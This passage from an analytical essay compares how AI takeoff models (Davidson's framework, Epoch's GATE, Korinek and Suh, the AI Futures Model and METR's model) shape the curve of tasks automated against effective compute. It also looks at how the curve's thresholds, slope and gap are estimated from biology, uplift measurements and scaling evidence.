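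Neither test shows that AI can readily perform 20% of all cognitive tasks by value. Both leave out work that depends on long-running relationships or on knowing how a particular company operates, and nobody has established how much of the world's pay goes to such work. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals use AI as an assistant on isolated tasks, delegating more and spending more time planning and checking. But the scores are hard to reconcile with a share still below 1%. For AI's share to be that low, work like the Remote Labor Index's projects would have to make up less than about 2.5% of cognitive work by pay, and AI would have to be useless for everything else.

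Davidson's takeoff period starts when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks, which requires both the ability to do them and enough compute to replace everyone who does them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on one task at a time, so even a high score on either wouldn't show that there is enough compute to replace those workers.

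## What shape do the models give the automation curve?

Researchers can't yet measure the automation share reliably even for today's AI, so modellers choose a formula for the automation curve and set a few of its parameters rather than trace the curve from data. The choice of formula matters most for the hardest tasks, because it determines whether a large enough training run produces AI that can do everything or some work always remains for people.

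Suppose it takes 10^32 effective FLOP to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 to train AI that can do 100%. At 10^34, halfway between the two in orders of magnitude, the formulas below give shares from 60% to about 91%.

### Davidson's interpolation

Davidson's median estimate of the effective compute needed for AGI is 10^36 FLOP. With his 4-OOM gap, that puts the 20% threshold at 10^32, as in the example. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he interpolates between the two, and the simplest way to do this is with a straight line in the logarithm of effective compute:

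share = 20% + 80% × (log C − log C20) ÷ (log C100 − log C20)

Between 20% and 100% automation, the share of tasks automated rises linearly with the logarithm of the effective compute used in the largest training run. If the 20% threshold is 10^32 FLOP and the 100% threshold is 10^36 FLOP, a run of 10^34 FLOP is halfway between them on a log scale, so the share is 20% + 80% × 2 ÷ 4, or 60%.

On this line every OOM adds 20 percentage points, so going from 80% to 100% takes the same tenfold increase in compute as going from 20% to 40%. In absolute terms, the training run has to grow by 9 × 10^32 FLOP to get from 20% to 40%, and by 9 × 10^35 FLOP, a thousand times as much, to get from 80% to 100%.

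The model has two automation shares, one for producing goods and services and one for research and development. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, an overview of its equations, these shares feed into three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research.

Davidson's summary gives the interpolation rule only for shares between 20% and 100%. The curve below 20% still affects the date of AGI, because AI that can do 5% or 10% of research tasks already speeds up progress a little. It doesn't directly affect takeoff time, which is measured from the 20% point.

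Extending the straight line downwards gives implausible results. It implies that AI trained with less than 10^31 FLOP automates no tasks, but customers were already paying for AI's work at the start of 2025, when the largest training run had used only about 5 × 10^25. Even if algorithms had become a thousand times as efficient since 2020, that run would fall well short of 10^31. Either the curve is flatter below 20% than above it, or the thresholds are lower than Davidson's best guesses.

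### GATE's line with a floor

Epoch AI deals with the lower end by adding a floor. In *GATE*, the curve has three pieces:

- share = f when C is at or below T ÷ 10^Δ
- share = f + (1 − f) × (log C − log T + Δ) ÷ Δ when C is between T ÷ 10^Δ and T
- share = 100% when C is above T

T is the effective compute needed for full automation, f is the share of tasks that machines can do at the start, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude below T at which the share starts to rise. C is again based on the largest training run, but Epoch raises it to account for the extra ability a model gains from more compute at run time.

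The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP, and users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. The default for f is 10%, with a range from 5% to 20%. The 10% default is much higher than Davidson's estimate of less than 1% for 2023, but Epoch's floor includes work that ordinary computers and other machines took over before modern AI, while Davidson's estimate covers only AI.

Epoch sets Δ as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and T. That distance is 10.8 OOMs. The paper's table of defaults lists the fraction as 0.55, but the explanation beneath it gives 0.52. At 0.55, Δ is about 5.9 OOMs, so the share begins to rise at roughly 10^30.6 FLOP. It then climbs by about 15 percentage points per OOM, compared with 20 on Davidson's line.

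Epoch's definition of the gap is also ambiguous. The definition of the fraction starts at the 20% threshold, but the formula starts at the point where the share leaves its 10% floor. If the formula is right, the share reaches 20% about 0.7 OOMs after leaving the floor, and the gap between 20% and 100% is about 5.3 OOMs instead of 5.9.

With the thresholds from the example, GATE's formula also gives 60% at 10^34 FLOP, because the floor doesn't change the line above 20%. The share reaches 100% at T, and larger runs can't raise it further.

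### Korinek and Suh's hardest task

The curves so far assume that there is a hardest task and that enough compute makes it automatable. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* treats this as an open question. Korinek and Suh define Φ(I) as the fraction of tasks with complexity at most I, where a task's complexity is the compute a machine needs to perform it. If machines can do tasks of complexity up to I, the automation share is Φ(I).

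When there is a hardest task, with complexity Imax, they use

Φ(I) = 1 − (1 − log I ÷ log Imax)^β

They set β to 1, which reduces the formula to log I ÷ log Imax. The share automated then rises linearly with log I, as it does in GATE. A larger β would mean more automation early on. Halfway to Imax in orders of magnitude, the share is 50% if β is 1 and 75% if β is 2.

When there is no hardest task, they use a Pareto distribution, which also describes the long tail of very large incomes:

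Φ(I) = 1 − I^(−λ)

The share of tasks left for people is I^(−λ), a power law. Each tenfold rise in I divides that share by 10^λ, so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Korinek and Suh then let I grow at a steady exponential rate and simulate what follows. They start with 60.8% of tasks automated, chosen so that workers initially receive 66% of income. In the scenario without a hardest task, which they call business as usual, the human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year, which would take it from 39% to about 14% in a century. In the two scenarios with a hardest task, full automation arrives after 20 years (about 2 percentage points of all tasks a year) or after 5 years (about 8 points a year).

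Under the power law, the human share in the example can't reach zero, so it has to shrink from 80% at 10^32 FLOP to some small number at 10^36. If that number is 1%, the share falls by a factor of 80 over 4 OOMs, or about 3 per OOM. At 10^34 FLOP, halfway through those OOMs, it has fallen by a factor of the square root of 80, or about 8.9, so people still do about 9% of the work and AI can do about 91%.

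This result depends on the 1% figure. If 5% of tasks were left for people at 10^36 FLOP, the share automated at 10^34 would be 80%. The power law also makes AGI hard to date. With 1% left for people at 10^36, AI can do 99.9% of tasks at about 10^38 FLOP and 99.99% at about 10^40. A forecaster who defines AGI as "about 100%" has to choose a cutoff, and each extra nine adds 2 OOMs to the compute required.

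Korinek and Suh's horizontal axis measures the compute needed to perform a task, while the example's measures the compute needed to train AI that can perform it. Using their curve here assumes that tasks requiring more compute to perform also require more compute to train AI for.

### What the tail means for wages

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, what happens to workers depends largely on whether there is a hardest task. In both scenarios that have one, wages collapse before full automation. In the five-year scenario, this happens after about three years. In the business-as-usual scenario, which has none, wages and output both keep rising.

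But an endless tail doesn't always protect wages. People's remaining work must also stay scarce relative to capital, and it won't if automation outpaces investment. With the paper's parameter values, wages eventually collapse if the human share of tasks shrinks faster than about 18% a year. In the power-law example, growth in effective compute of half an OOM a year would shrink the human share by about 42% a year, so by Korinek and Suh's reasoning, wages would collapse even though some work always remained for people.

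Korinek and Suh also mix the two distributions, giving weight ω to the one with a hardest task and 1 − ω to the one with an endless tail. If ω were 0.8, AI would eventually be able to do four-fifths of the work completely, and the other fifth would follow the power law. They use the mixture to model a world where AI rapidly takes over much of the economy but legal or cultural barriers protect the rest. Wages in that simulation collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

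### The AI Futures Model's logistic curve

The AI Futures Model uses an S-shaped curve called a logistic. Its automation share covers the coding done in an AI company's research, not all cognitive work. The formula is

share = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log E − log E0)))

E is effective compute, L is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches, E0 is the effective compute at which the share is half of L, and k sets how steep the curve is.

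If the logistic's ceiling, L, were 100%, AI could never do all the coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore sets L to 105% by default, so that the curve crosses 100% at a finite amount of compute. The curve is meaningful only up to that point, which marks an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The model estimates the compute needed for an Automated Coder separately and fits the logistic to that estimate, so the curve affects how quickly coding speeds up along the way but not how much compute full automation takes.

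The example is easier to calculate with the ratio of the share to the distance left to the 105% ceiling, because this ratio grows by the same factor with every OOM. At 10^32 FLOP the ratio is 20 ÷ 85, or 0.235, and at 10^36 it is 100 ÷ 5, or 20. Halfway, at 10^34, it is the square root of 0.235 × 20, or about 2.17, which gives a share of 105% × 2.17 ÷ 3.17, or about 72%.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, calls the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary". The choice of ceiling has a large effect on the middle of the curve. If the curve must pass through 20% at 10^32 and 100% at 10^36, a ceiling of 101% gives 84% at the midpoint, 110% gives 66%, and 120% gives 60%, the same as a straight line. METR's own model uses a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, so AI never does all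 the work in that model.

### Same end points, different paths

The table shows the automation share at each OOM in the example. The shares are calculated from the example's thresholds and are not forecasts from the models.

| Curve | 10^32 | 10^33 | 10^34 | 10^35 | 10^36 | Reaches 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Davidson, GATE, Korinek and Suh with a hardest task) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Yes, at 10^36 |
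| Logistic with a 105% ceiling (AI Futures Model) | 20% | 44% | 72% | 91% | 100% | Yes, at 10^36 |
| Logistic with a 100% ceiling, set to 99% at 10^36 | 20% | 53% | 83% | 96% | 99% | Never |
| Power law, set to 99% at 10^36 (Korinek and Suh without a hardest task) | 20% | 73% | 91% | 97% | 99% | Never |

The difference between 60% and 91% automation is larger than it looks, because the tasks left to people often limit the pace of work. At 10^34 FLOP, people still do 40% of tasks on the straight line, 28% on the logistic with a 105% ceiling and 9% on the power law. If AI did its tasks almost instantly and people moved to the rest, the same workforce could do 2.5, 3.6 or 11 times as much work, respectively. If that work is AI research, a curve that rises early also speeds up the rest of takeoff.

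The straight line and the power law also differ in how many OOMs the last tasks require. On the straight line, the last percentage point takes only 0.05 OOMs, so a developer who has reached 99% is nearly finished. On the power law, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as many OOMs as going from 20% to 91%.

### Why modellers chose these shapes

Epoch AI says GATE uses a straight line to keep the model tractable, and that any other function could replace it. The program that solves the model also works better with a gradual curve. Epoch warns users that a very small Δ makes automation jump and can make the results unstable.

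Korinek and Suh argue that there is a hardest task because the human brain has finite computing power, so the tasks it can perform must have finite complexity. This is a good argument about what AI could do, provided developers can find the right algorithms, but it doesn't settle what people will let AI do. Korinek and Suh mention that society may choose to keep some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers for people, and no amount of compute would change that choice. A curve that reaches 100% is therefore better suited to Davidson's question, what AI could readily do, than to forecasts of how much work AI will do.

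The 20-year and 5-year deadlines in their scenarios are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the business-as-usual scenario, a 1% annual decline in the human share produces output growth of about 2% a year, close to what advanced countries have had over the past century. This match shows that the power law is compatible with slow automation by earlier machines, but not that the same curve will hold for AI.

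METR uses a logistic because it is the simplest function that turns any number into a share between 0% and 100%, and because it fits the intuition that once AI does more than half of the research, each further gain in ability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the same property into a different model, where each doubling of the length of task AI can complete automates an equal fraction of the remaining work.

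The intuition about constant fractions supports a curve that never reaches 100% better than it supports the AI Futures Model's version. In the example, the human share on the logistic with a 105% ceiling falls from 56% to 28% to 9% to zero in successive OOMs. AI takes over half of the remaining work in one OOM, about two-thirds in the next and all of it in the last. The higher ceiling means the hardest tasks are automated faster than the intuition implies, so it needs a separate justification, such as the brain's finite capacity.

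### Can data tell the shapes apart?

To test the curves, researchers would need the automation share at several levels of effective compute, measured on the same tasks with the same weights. No such series exists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the automated share "is not observed" even for AI research, because nobody has a complete list of its tasks. The closest attempt it cites is by Favaro and Wright, who in 2026 sorted Anthropic's work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. This gives a share for one company's research, and researchers would have to repeat the exercise across several generations of models to show a curve.

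Past data don't help much either. METR says that testing its model on the years before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

Even a good series of measurements might not distinguish the curves early on. In the example, at 10^32.5 FLOP the straight line gives 30% and the logistic with a 105% ceiling gives 31%. The methods in the previous section gave estimates for current AI ranging from about 0.3% to 74%, so they couldn't detect a one-point difference. The power law gives 54% at 10^32.5 FLOP, which would be easier to distinguish, but only if researchers already knew the upper threshold.

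The shape of the automation curve is unknown, and early measurements don't determine it. Suppose researchers establish that AI can do exactly 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 30% at 10^32.5. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% at 10^36, and a logistic with a 105% ceiling reaches it at about 10^36.2. A power law through the same points reaches only about 73% at 10^36 and 99% at about 10^48, and it never reaches 100%. All three curves fit the measurements perfectly, but the power law needs about 12 OOMs more compute to reach 99% than the other two need to reach 100%.

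AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Epoch AI says that GATE is most useful for studying in general terms how automation and growth affect each other, and that its numerical predictions are much less reliable. GATE also has an optional setting in which investors are unsure which of several automation curves (five by default) is correct, and update their beliefs as they see how much AI can do. Similarly, a forecaster can run a takeoff model with more than one curve. A result that holds for both the straight line and the power law doesn't depend on knowing how hard the last tasks are.

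## How are the curve's end points and slope set?

Davidson's straight line needs two numbers, the effective compute for full automation and the size of the gap below it. A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling needs one known point and a steepness. Modellers have mostly taken the top threshold from estimates of the brain's computation, then checked the bottom against what AI can already do. Since early 2026, some have instead worked upwards from the present, using estimates of how much AI speeds up the people who build it.

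### The top threshold comes from biology

Cotra's main approach, which scales up a neural network to the brain's level of computation, estimates how much training such a network would need. In simplified form,

training compute ≈ FLOP per second of thinking × seconds of thinking per example × number of examples

Suppose a network uses 10^15 FLOP per second, the standard estimate for the brain, and training takes 10^15 examples (an invented number). If the network has to run for 10 seconds on each example, training takes 10^31 FLOP. If it has to run for a month, or about 2.6 million seconds, training takes 2.6 × 10^36 FLOP, about 5 orders of magnitude more.

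Cotra combined this approach with her other anchors into one probability distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI. Davidson starts from that distribution but assumes that AGI takes ten times as much compute as transformative AI. He also gives a 4% probability, rather than 10%, that training needs more computation than evolution used. His median for AGI is about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

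He acknowledges that this is higher than some other estimates, so he also ran his model with a median of about 10^31. The median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2034, and median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Epoch AI's default of 10^36.5 FLOP for full automation also comes from Cotra, so its similarity to Davidson's figure is little evidence that either is right. *GATE* uses Cotra's figure for transformative AI as the requirement for full automation, whereas Davidson first multiplies it by ten.

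Biology can also give a much lower number. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life, 12 OOMs less than Davidson's median. But by the start of 2025 the largest training run had used about 50 times that much, and the resulting model was far from doing all cognitive work. Current algorithms clearly learn less from each FLOP than people do, though nobody knows how much less, and the biological anchors can't be used to find out.

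### Checking the bottom against the present

Modellers have better evidence about the bottom of the curve, because they can rule out any curve that implies today's AI can do far more than it does. Davidson ran his model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters and used this test to filter the draws. Suppose one draw puts AGI at 10^30 FLOP and the effective FLOP gap at 6 OOMs. The 20% threshold is then 10^24 FLOP. Developers had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a single training run by 2023, so AI should already have been doing more than a fifth of cognitive work. If the gap is the same but AGI is at 10^36 FLOP, the 20% threshold is 10^30 FLOP and there is no contradiction.

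Davidson rejected any draw that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development (R&D), and drew again. He didn't change the AGI requirement when he redrew, because Cotra had already adjusted it to reflect that transformative AI didn't seem close. Rejecting a draw therefore usually meant replacing a wide gap with a narrower one. The median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3, or from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000, and median takeoff fell from about five years to about four. The 3.3 figure is an estimate that combines Davidson's guess of 4 OOMs with his distribution for AGI and his two limits on what AI could do in 2023.

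*GATE* bases its floor of 10% of tasks automated on two pieces of economic history. Spending on compute had reached about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which corresponds to 10% of tasks automated in GATE's equations. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also found that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% on net between 1987 and 2017. Epoch has the curve start rising about 5 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of early 2025, because it expects training compute to grow that much in a decade and other researchers had predicted substantial automation within a decade. Some of that research measured exposure to AI rather than automation.

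### Would the filter still hold in 2026?

Davidson's two limits still look reasonable for 2023, but AI has probably passed both since then. AI revenue, roughly corrected for price, suggests that AI has automated between 0.4% and 3.6% of cognitive tasks, and AI's scores on freelance projects are hard to reconcile with a share below 1%.

The evidence against the 5% limit on R&D is stronger, at least for software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so neither figure is an automation share. Uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it, is easier to convert. In Davidson's model, AI that automates a share x of tasks multiplies output by

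between 1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3

If AI automates 5% of tasks, the uplift is between 1.05 and 1.17. The lower figure applies if AI only frees people to do the remaining tasks. The higher one applies if AI labour is unlimited and extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for too little work on the others.

Recent estimates are well above that. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research puts Anthropic's labour productivity gain at around 1.6, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project puts uplift in coding at AI companies at about 2. If either is right, applying Davidson's filter to 2026 would discard the simulations that match reality. However, these estimates cover software research at a few companies, while Davidson's limit also covers chip design.

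A filter for 2026 would have to reject simulations in which AI can do too little or too much. Suppose the best AI of 2026 was trained with about 10^28 effective FLOP. With AGI at 10^36 and a gap of 4 OOMs, this AI is 4 OOMs short of the 20% threshold, so it could do several per cent of cognitive work only if the curve had a long, shallow stretch below 20%. With AGI at 10^31 and the same gap, it could already do 40%. The evidence from 2026 fits somewhere between these cases, so an updated filter would probably lower the top threshold, widen the gap, or both.

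### Getting the slope from uplift

In a February 2026 METR research note, Thomas Kwa tries to forecast, without using biology, when AI will automate AI research. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The automated share of AI R&D follows a logistic curve, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated work by a constant factor. Kwa assumes that people do only the tasks AI can't, that they never have to wait for AI to finish its tasks, and that no task can substitute for another. Uplift is then 1 ÷ (1 − automated share).

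He guesses that AI had automated 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026, which means an uplift between 1.33 and 2. For the slope, he guesses that effective compute must grow by a factor between 4.5 and 67 to raise the share from 50% to 73%. On a logistic curve, going from 20% to 95% then takes between 2.8 and 7.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. A shallower slope and faster diminishing returns to software research delay that date more than almost any other change. One reader added bottlenecks to the model and found that they delayed automation by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute seemed to matter much more.

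In a discussion of METR's note on the forum LessWrong, Kwa argued that rough knowledge of uplift already limits how shallow the slope can be. He took an uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026 from AI Futures Project's website, which described AI as equivalent to having 1.6 times as many software engineers. The calculation goes as follows:

1. With an uplift of 1.6, the automated share is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%. The ratio of automated to unautomated work is 37.5 ÷ 62.5, or 0.6.
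2. Kwa supposes that the share a year earlier was at most 20%, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio therefore grew at least 2.4-fold in a year. The natural logarithm of 2.4 is 0.88, so the share rose by 0.88 logits, the unit in which a logistic is a straight line.
3. A share of 95% is a ratio of 19. Getting there from 0.25 takes a 76-fold increase, or 4.9 years of growth at 2.4-fold a year.
4. Kwa puts the yearly growth of effective compute at 45-fold, or 1.65 OOMs. The distance from 20% to 95% is then 4.9 × 1.65, or about 8 OOMs.

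Eight OOMs is an upper limit, because a share below 20% at the start of 2025 would mean a steeper rise. The distance also depends on how fast effective compute grows. In Kwa's note, algorithms improve 5-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold, or 1.1 OOMs. At that rate the distance is only 5.5 OOMs. If growth stays constant, crossing it takes 4.9 years in both cases, because a faster assumed growth rate increases the distance and the speed in the same proportion. But Kwa expects compute to grow more slowly after 2029, so he concluded only that 95% would arrive before about 2045. He was arguing against settings of the AI Futures Model that put the automation of coding as late as 2049.

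One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift, or about the trend it follows, to support this. Nobody had shown that the share follows a logistic curve or that uplift converts into a share in the way Kwa assumed. The developer thought uplift might give slightly tighter estimates than METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, but doubted they would be much tighter. Kwa and the developer agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

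The developer also corrected the 1.6 to 1.8 because the website was out of date. This raises the automated share to 44% and makes the curve steeper. The table repeats Kwa's calculation for both figures and for the ends of his own guessed range for uplift, 1.4 and 2.5.

| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Automated share | Rise in a year from 20% (logits) | 20% to 95% if effective compute grows 45-fold a year | 20% to 95% if it grows 13-fold a year |
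|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 0.47 | 15 OOMs | 10 OOMs |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 0.88 | 8 OOMs | 5.5 OOMs |
| 1.8 | 44% | 1.16 | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 2.5 | 60% | 1.79 | 4 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs |

Plausible values of uplift imply gaps ranging from narrow to far wider than Davidson considered likely. Kwa's argument is strongest against very shallow curves, and it holds only if uplift was well above 1.4.

By August 2026, AI Futures Project preferred to calibrate the model using uplift. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling of uplift minus 1 every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

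This is the same calculation as Kwa's, because if uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − share), then uplift minus 1 equals share ÷ (1 − share), the ratio of automated to unautomated work. That ratio grows about 5-fold a year in Kokotajlo's model and at least 2.4-fold in Kwa's, so the automated share takes 2.6 years to rise from 20% to 95% at Kokotajlo's rate and up to 4.9 years at Kwa's.

In the full AI Futures Model, the developers now enter current uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. The top threshold is therefore extrapolated from the present and does not rely on a brain-based estimate. It applies only to coding, and other cognitive work may not follow a curve with the same slope.

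### How good are the uplift numbers?

This method is very sensitive to small errors when uplift is low. A METR study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. Uplift minus 1 is five times larger at the top of that range than at the bottom, a difference of almost a year of progress if it doubles every 5 months. METR also thought both figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

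This reluctance has made controlled trials expensive. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried a cheaper method. It used 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff did with Claude Code, and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. These estimates cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, so they are probably much higher than the gain on all of a person's work.

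Surveys take even less effort, but people judge their own speed badly. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI roughly quadrupled their output. Todd doubts that the true gain is so large, since the survey was informal and the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to respond. By Kwa's formula, an uplift of 4 means AI has automated 75% of the work, while Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 means 37.5%.

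The growth rate is less well supported than the level. AI Futures Project bases it partly on a rise in Anthropic's surveys from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 1.25 is a 2025 median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 is a 2026 geometric mean. Kokotajlo partly allows for this weakness by choosing a doubling time longer than the surveys imply.

Records of output avoid the problem of self-reports. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) starts from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work can partly replace each other, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The result depends little on how easily one replaces the other and more on the quality of the code. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, as METR's early data very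 loosely suggest, uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

His result also undermines the formula that turns uplift into an automation share. If no task could substitute for another, making code instant would only double the time available for everything else, so researchers could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise is impossible under that assumption unless much of the code is padding or has little value. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the same uplift corresponds to a smaller share. At the upper end of Davidson's formula, an uplift of 2.83 means AI has automated 29% of the work, compared with 65% on the formula Kwa used to fit the curve.

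## How wide is the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation?

Uplift gives a rough slope for AI research at a few companies, but takeoff models need the gap for all cognitive work, and nobody can measure that gap directly. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. He gathered evidence from machine learning, biology and the way people organise work, and weighted each piece from 1 to 5. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists the evidence roughly as follows.

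| Evidence | What it implies for the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Sets a ceiling | 5 |
| What current AI can't do | Lowers the ceiling | 3 |
| Differences between domains, such as the spread across benchmarks | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
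| Animal brain size | Best guess 3 OOMs, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Training on long tasks | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Narrower than otherwise | 4 |

### The ceiling

Davidson sets an upper limit on the gap by comparing the compute needed for AGI with training runs too small to produce AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks. His median estimate for AGI is 10^36 FLOP, 11.5 OOMs above the largest training run when he wrote, so the gap had to be smaller than that. He also judged that a run 300 times larger, at about 10^27 FLOP, would still fall short of 20%, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs.

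The *Takeoff speeds report* also has a rougher calculation. Market estimates suggested that the value of AI's work doubled about every two years, while training runs grew by about 1 OOM over the same period. If the AI of 2022 could do 1% of cognitive tasks, which is a generous assumption, getting to 20% takes a little over four doublings, and so a little over 4 OOMs. That puts the 20% threshold above 3 × 10^28 FLOP and the ceiling on the gap at 7.5 OOMs. This may explain why Davidson's summary gives 7.5 OOMs as the ceiling before it allows for the limits of current AI, a figure Astral Codex Ten considers a simple error.

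The argument for a ceiling is sound, but the ceiling's value depends on how much compute AGI is estimated to need. If AGI needed only 10^30 FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 OOMs, and if it needed 10^38 or more, his guess would rise to 5 or 6. Once AI can readily perform 20% of tasks, the same argument gives a minimum gap instead of a maximum. Suppose again that the best AI of 2026 is trained with about 10^28 effective FLOP and that AGI needs 10^36. The gap is less than 8 OOMs if this AI can't yet readily perform 20% of tasks, and at least 8 if it can.

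### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Davidson guessed that once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would let it do all of them. People who have used both models can judge how large that improvement was. GPT-3's training run used about 100 times as many FLOP as GPT-2's, and Davidson assumes that better algorithms made each FLOP worth three times as much. Together these make a 300-fold difference, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so two such improvements imply a gap of 5 OOMs.

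The Chinchilla scaling law, published in 2022, showed that language models learn more from the same compute when developers increase the training data along with model size. Better use of compute shrinks the gap, so he then reduced it to 4 OOMs. But language tasks are only part of cognitive work, so he treated 4 as a soft lower bound and kept 5 as his best guess.

Test scores are consistent with this but don't narrow it down much. In the papers he looked at, 2 OOMs of training compute raised scores on large collections of language tests by about 10% to 40%. If those are percentage points, an 80-point rise takes 4 to 16 OOMs.

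Davidson also used the board game Go, where players have Elo ratings. The best player is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Crossing the human range therefore took four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work that Open Philanthropy requested, calls the evidence for the gap a high-severity problem. The gap is the distance between the paid tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. A single domain isn't enough to measure this distance, because AI had already crossed the whole human range in some domains when it had barely started on others. Go might even overstate the gap, since only the very best players can make a living from it. Davidson acknowledges this, and estimates that the distance from just below professional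 level to the top is only 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

This objection is decisive against the Go comparison but weaker against the GPT comparison, because language tasks make up much of cognitive work and vary a lot in difficulty.

### Brain size and IQ

The argument for a narrow gap starts from differences between people:

1. Studies of brain volume suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points.
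2. Assume that a larger brain does proportionally more computation, and that a larger AI model gains as much from the extra computation as a person would.
3. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it adds roughly 110 IQ points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155.
4. Davidson guesses that an AI at the bottom of this range could do less than 20% of tasks, and one at the top could do nearly all of them.
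5. Under the Chinchilla law, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much training compute. The gap is therefore 2 OOMs.

The gap could be even narrower. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much compute over a lifetime, which suggests a gap of 1 order of magnitude (OOM). If the relevant range of IQ is 70 to 125, the estimate halves again to 0.5 OOM.

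The reviewer agrees that the Chinchilla law shouldn't apply here. Across species, bigger brains seem to take longer to learn. Cats understand at about two weeks old that a hidden object still exists, while humans take about eight months. But the reviewer knows of no evidence that this pattern holds within a species, so they would halve the estimate from human brains.

Step 1 may also exaggerate the effect of brain size. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out that ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways. Harmful mutations may do the same. The standard deviation of human brain volume is only about 12%, so a tenfold increase is far outside the range the studies observed.

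The most serious objection is that AI has a different mix of strengths from a person. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI on ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, with 10 points for matching a well-educated adult on each. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing long-term memories. Ordinary differences in brain size don't produce people with that profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that such a system doesn't match a well-educated adult, because the comparison covers the whole profile.

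AI's uneven abilities widen the gap at both ends. AI can start doing paid work early, in areas where it is unusually strong, but it can't do everything until its weakest ability is good enough. The reviewer charts tasks by the IQ people need for them and by how hard they are for AI compared with people. Brain-size evidence covers only the IQ axis, and AI also has to cross the other one, so 1 or 2 OOMs is a lower bound, possibly a very loose one.

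### Chimpanzees and rats

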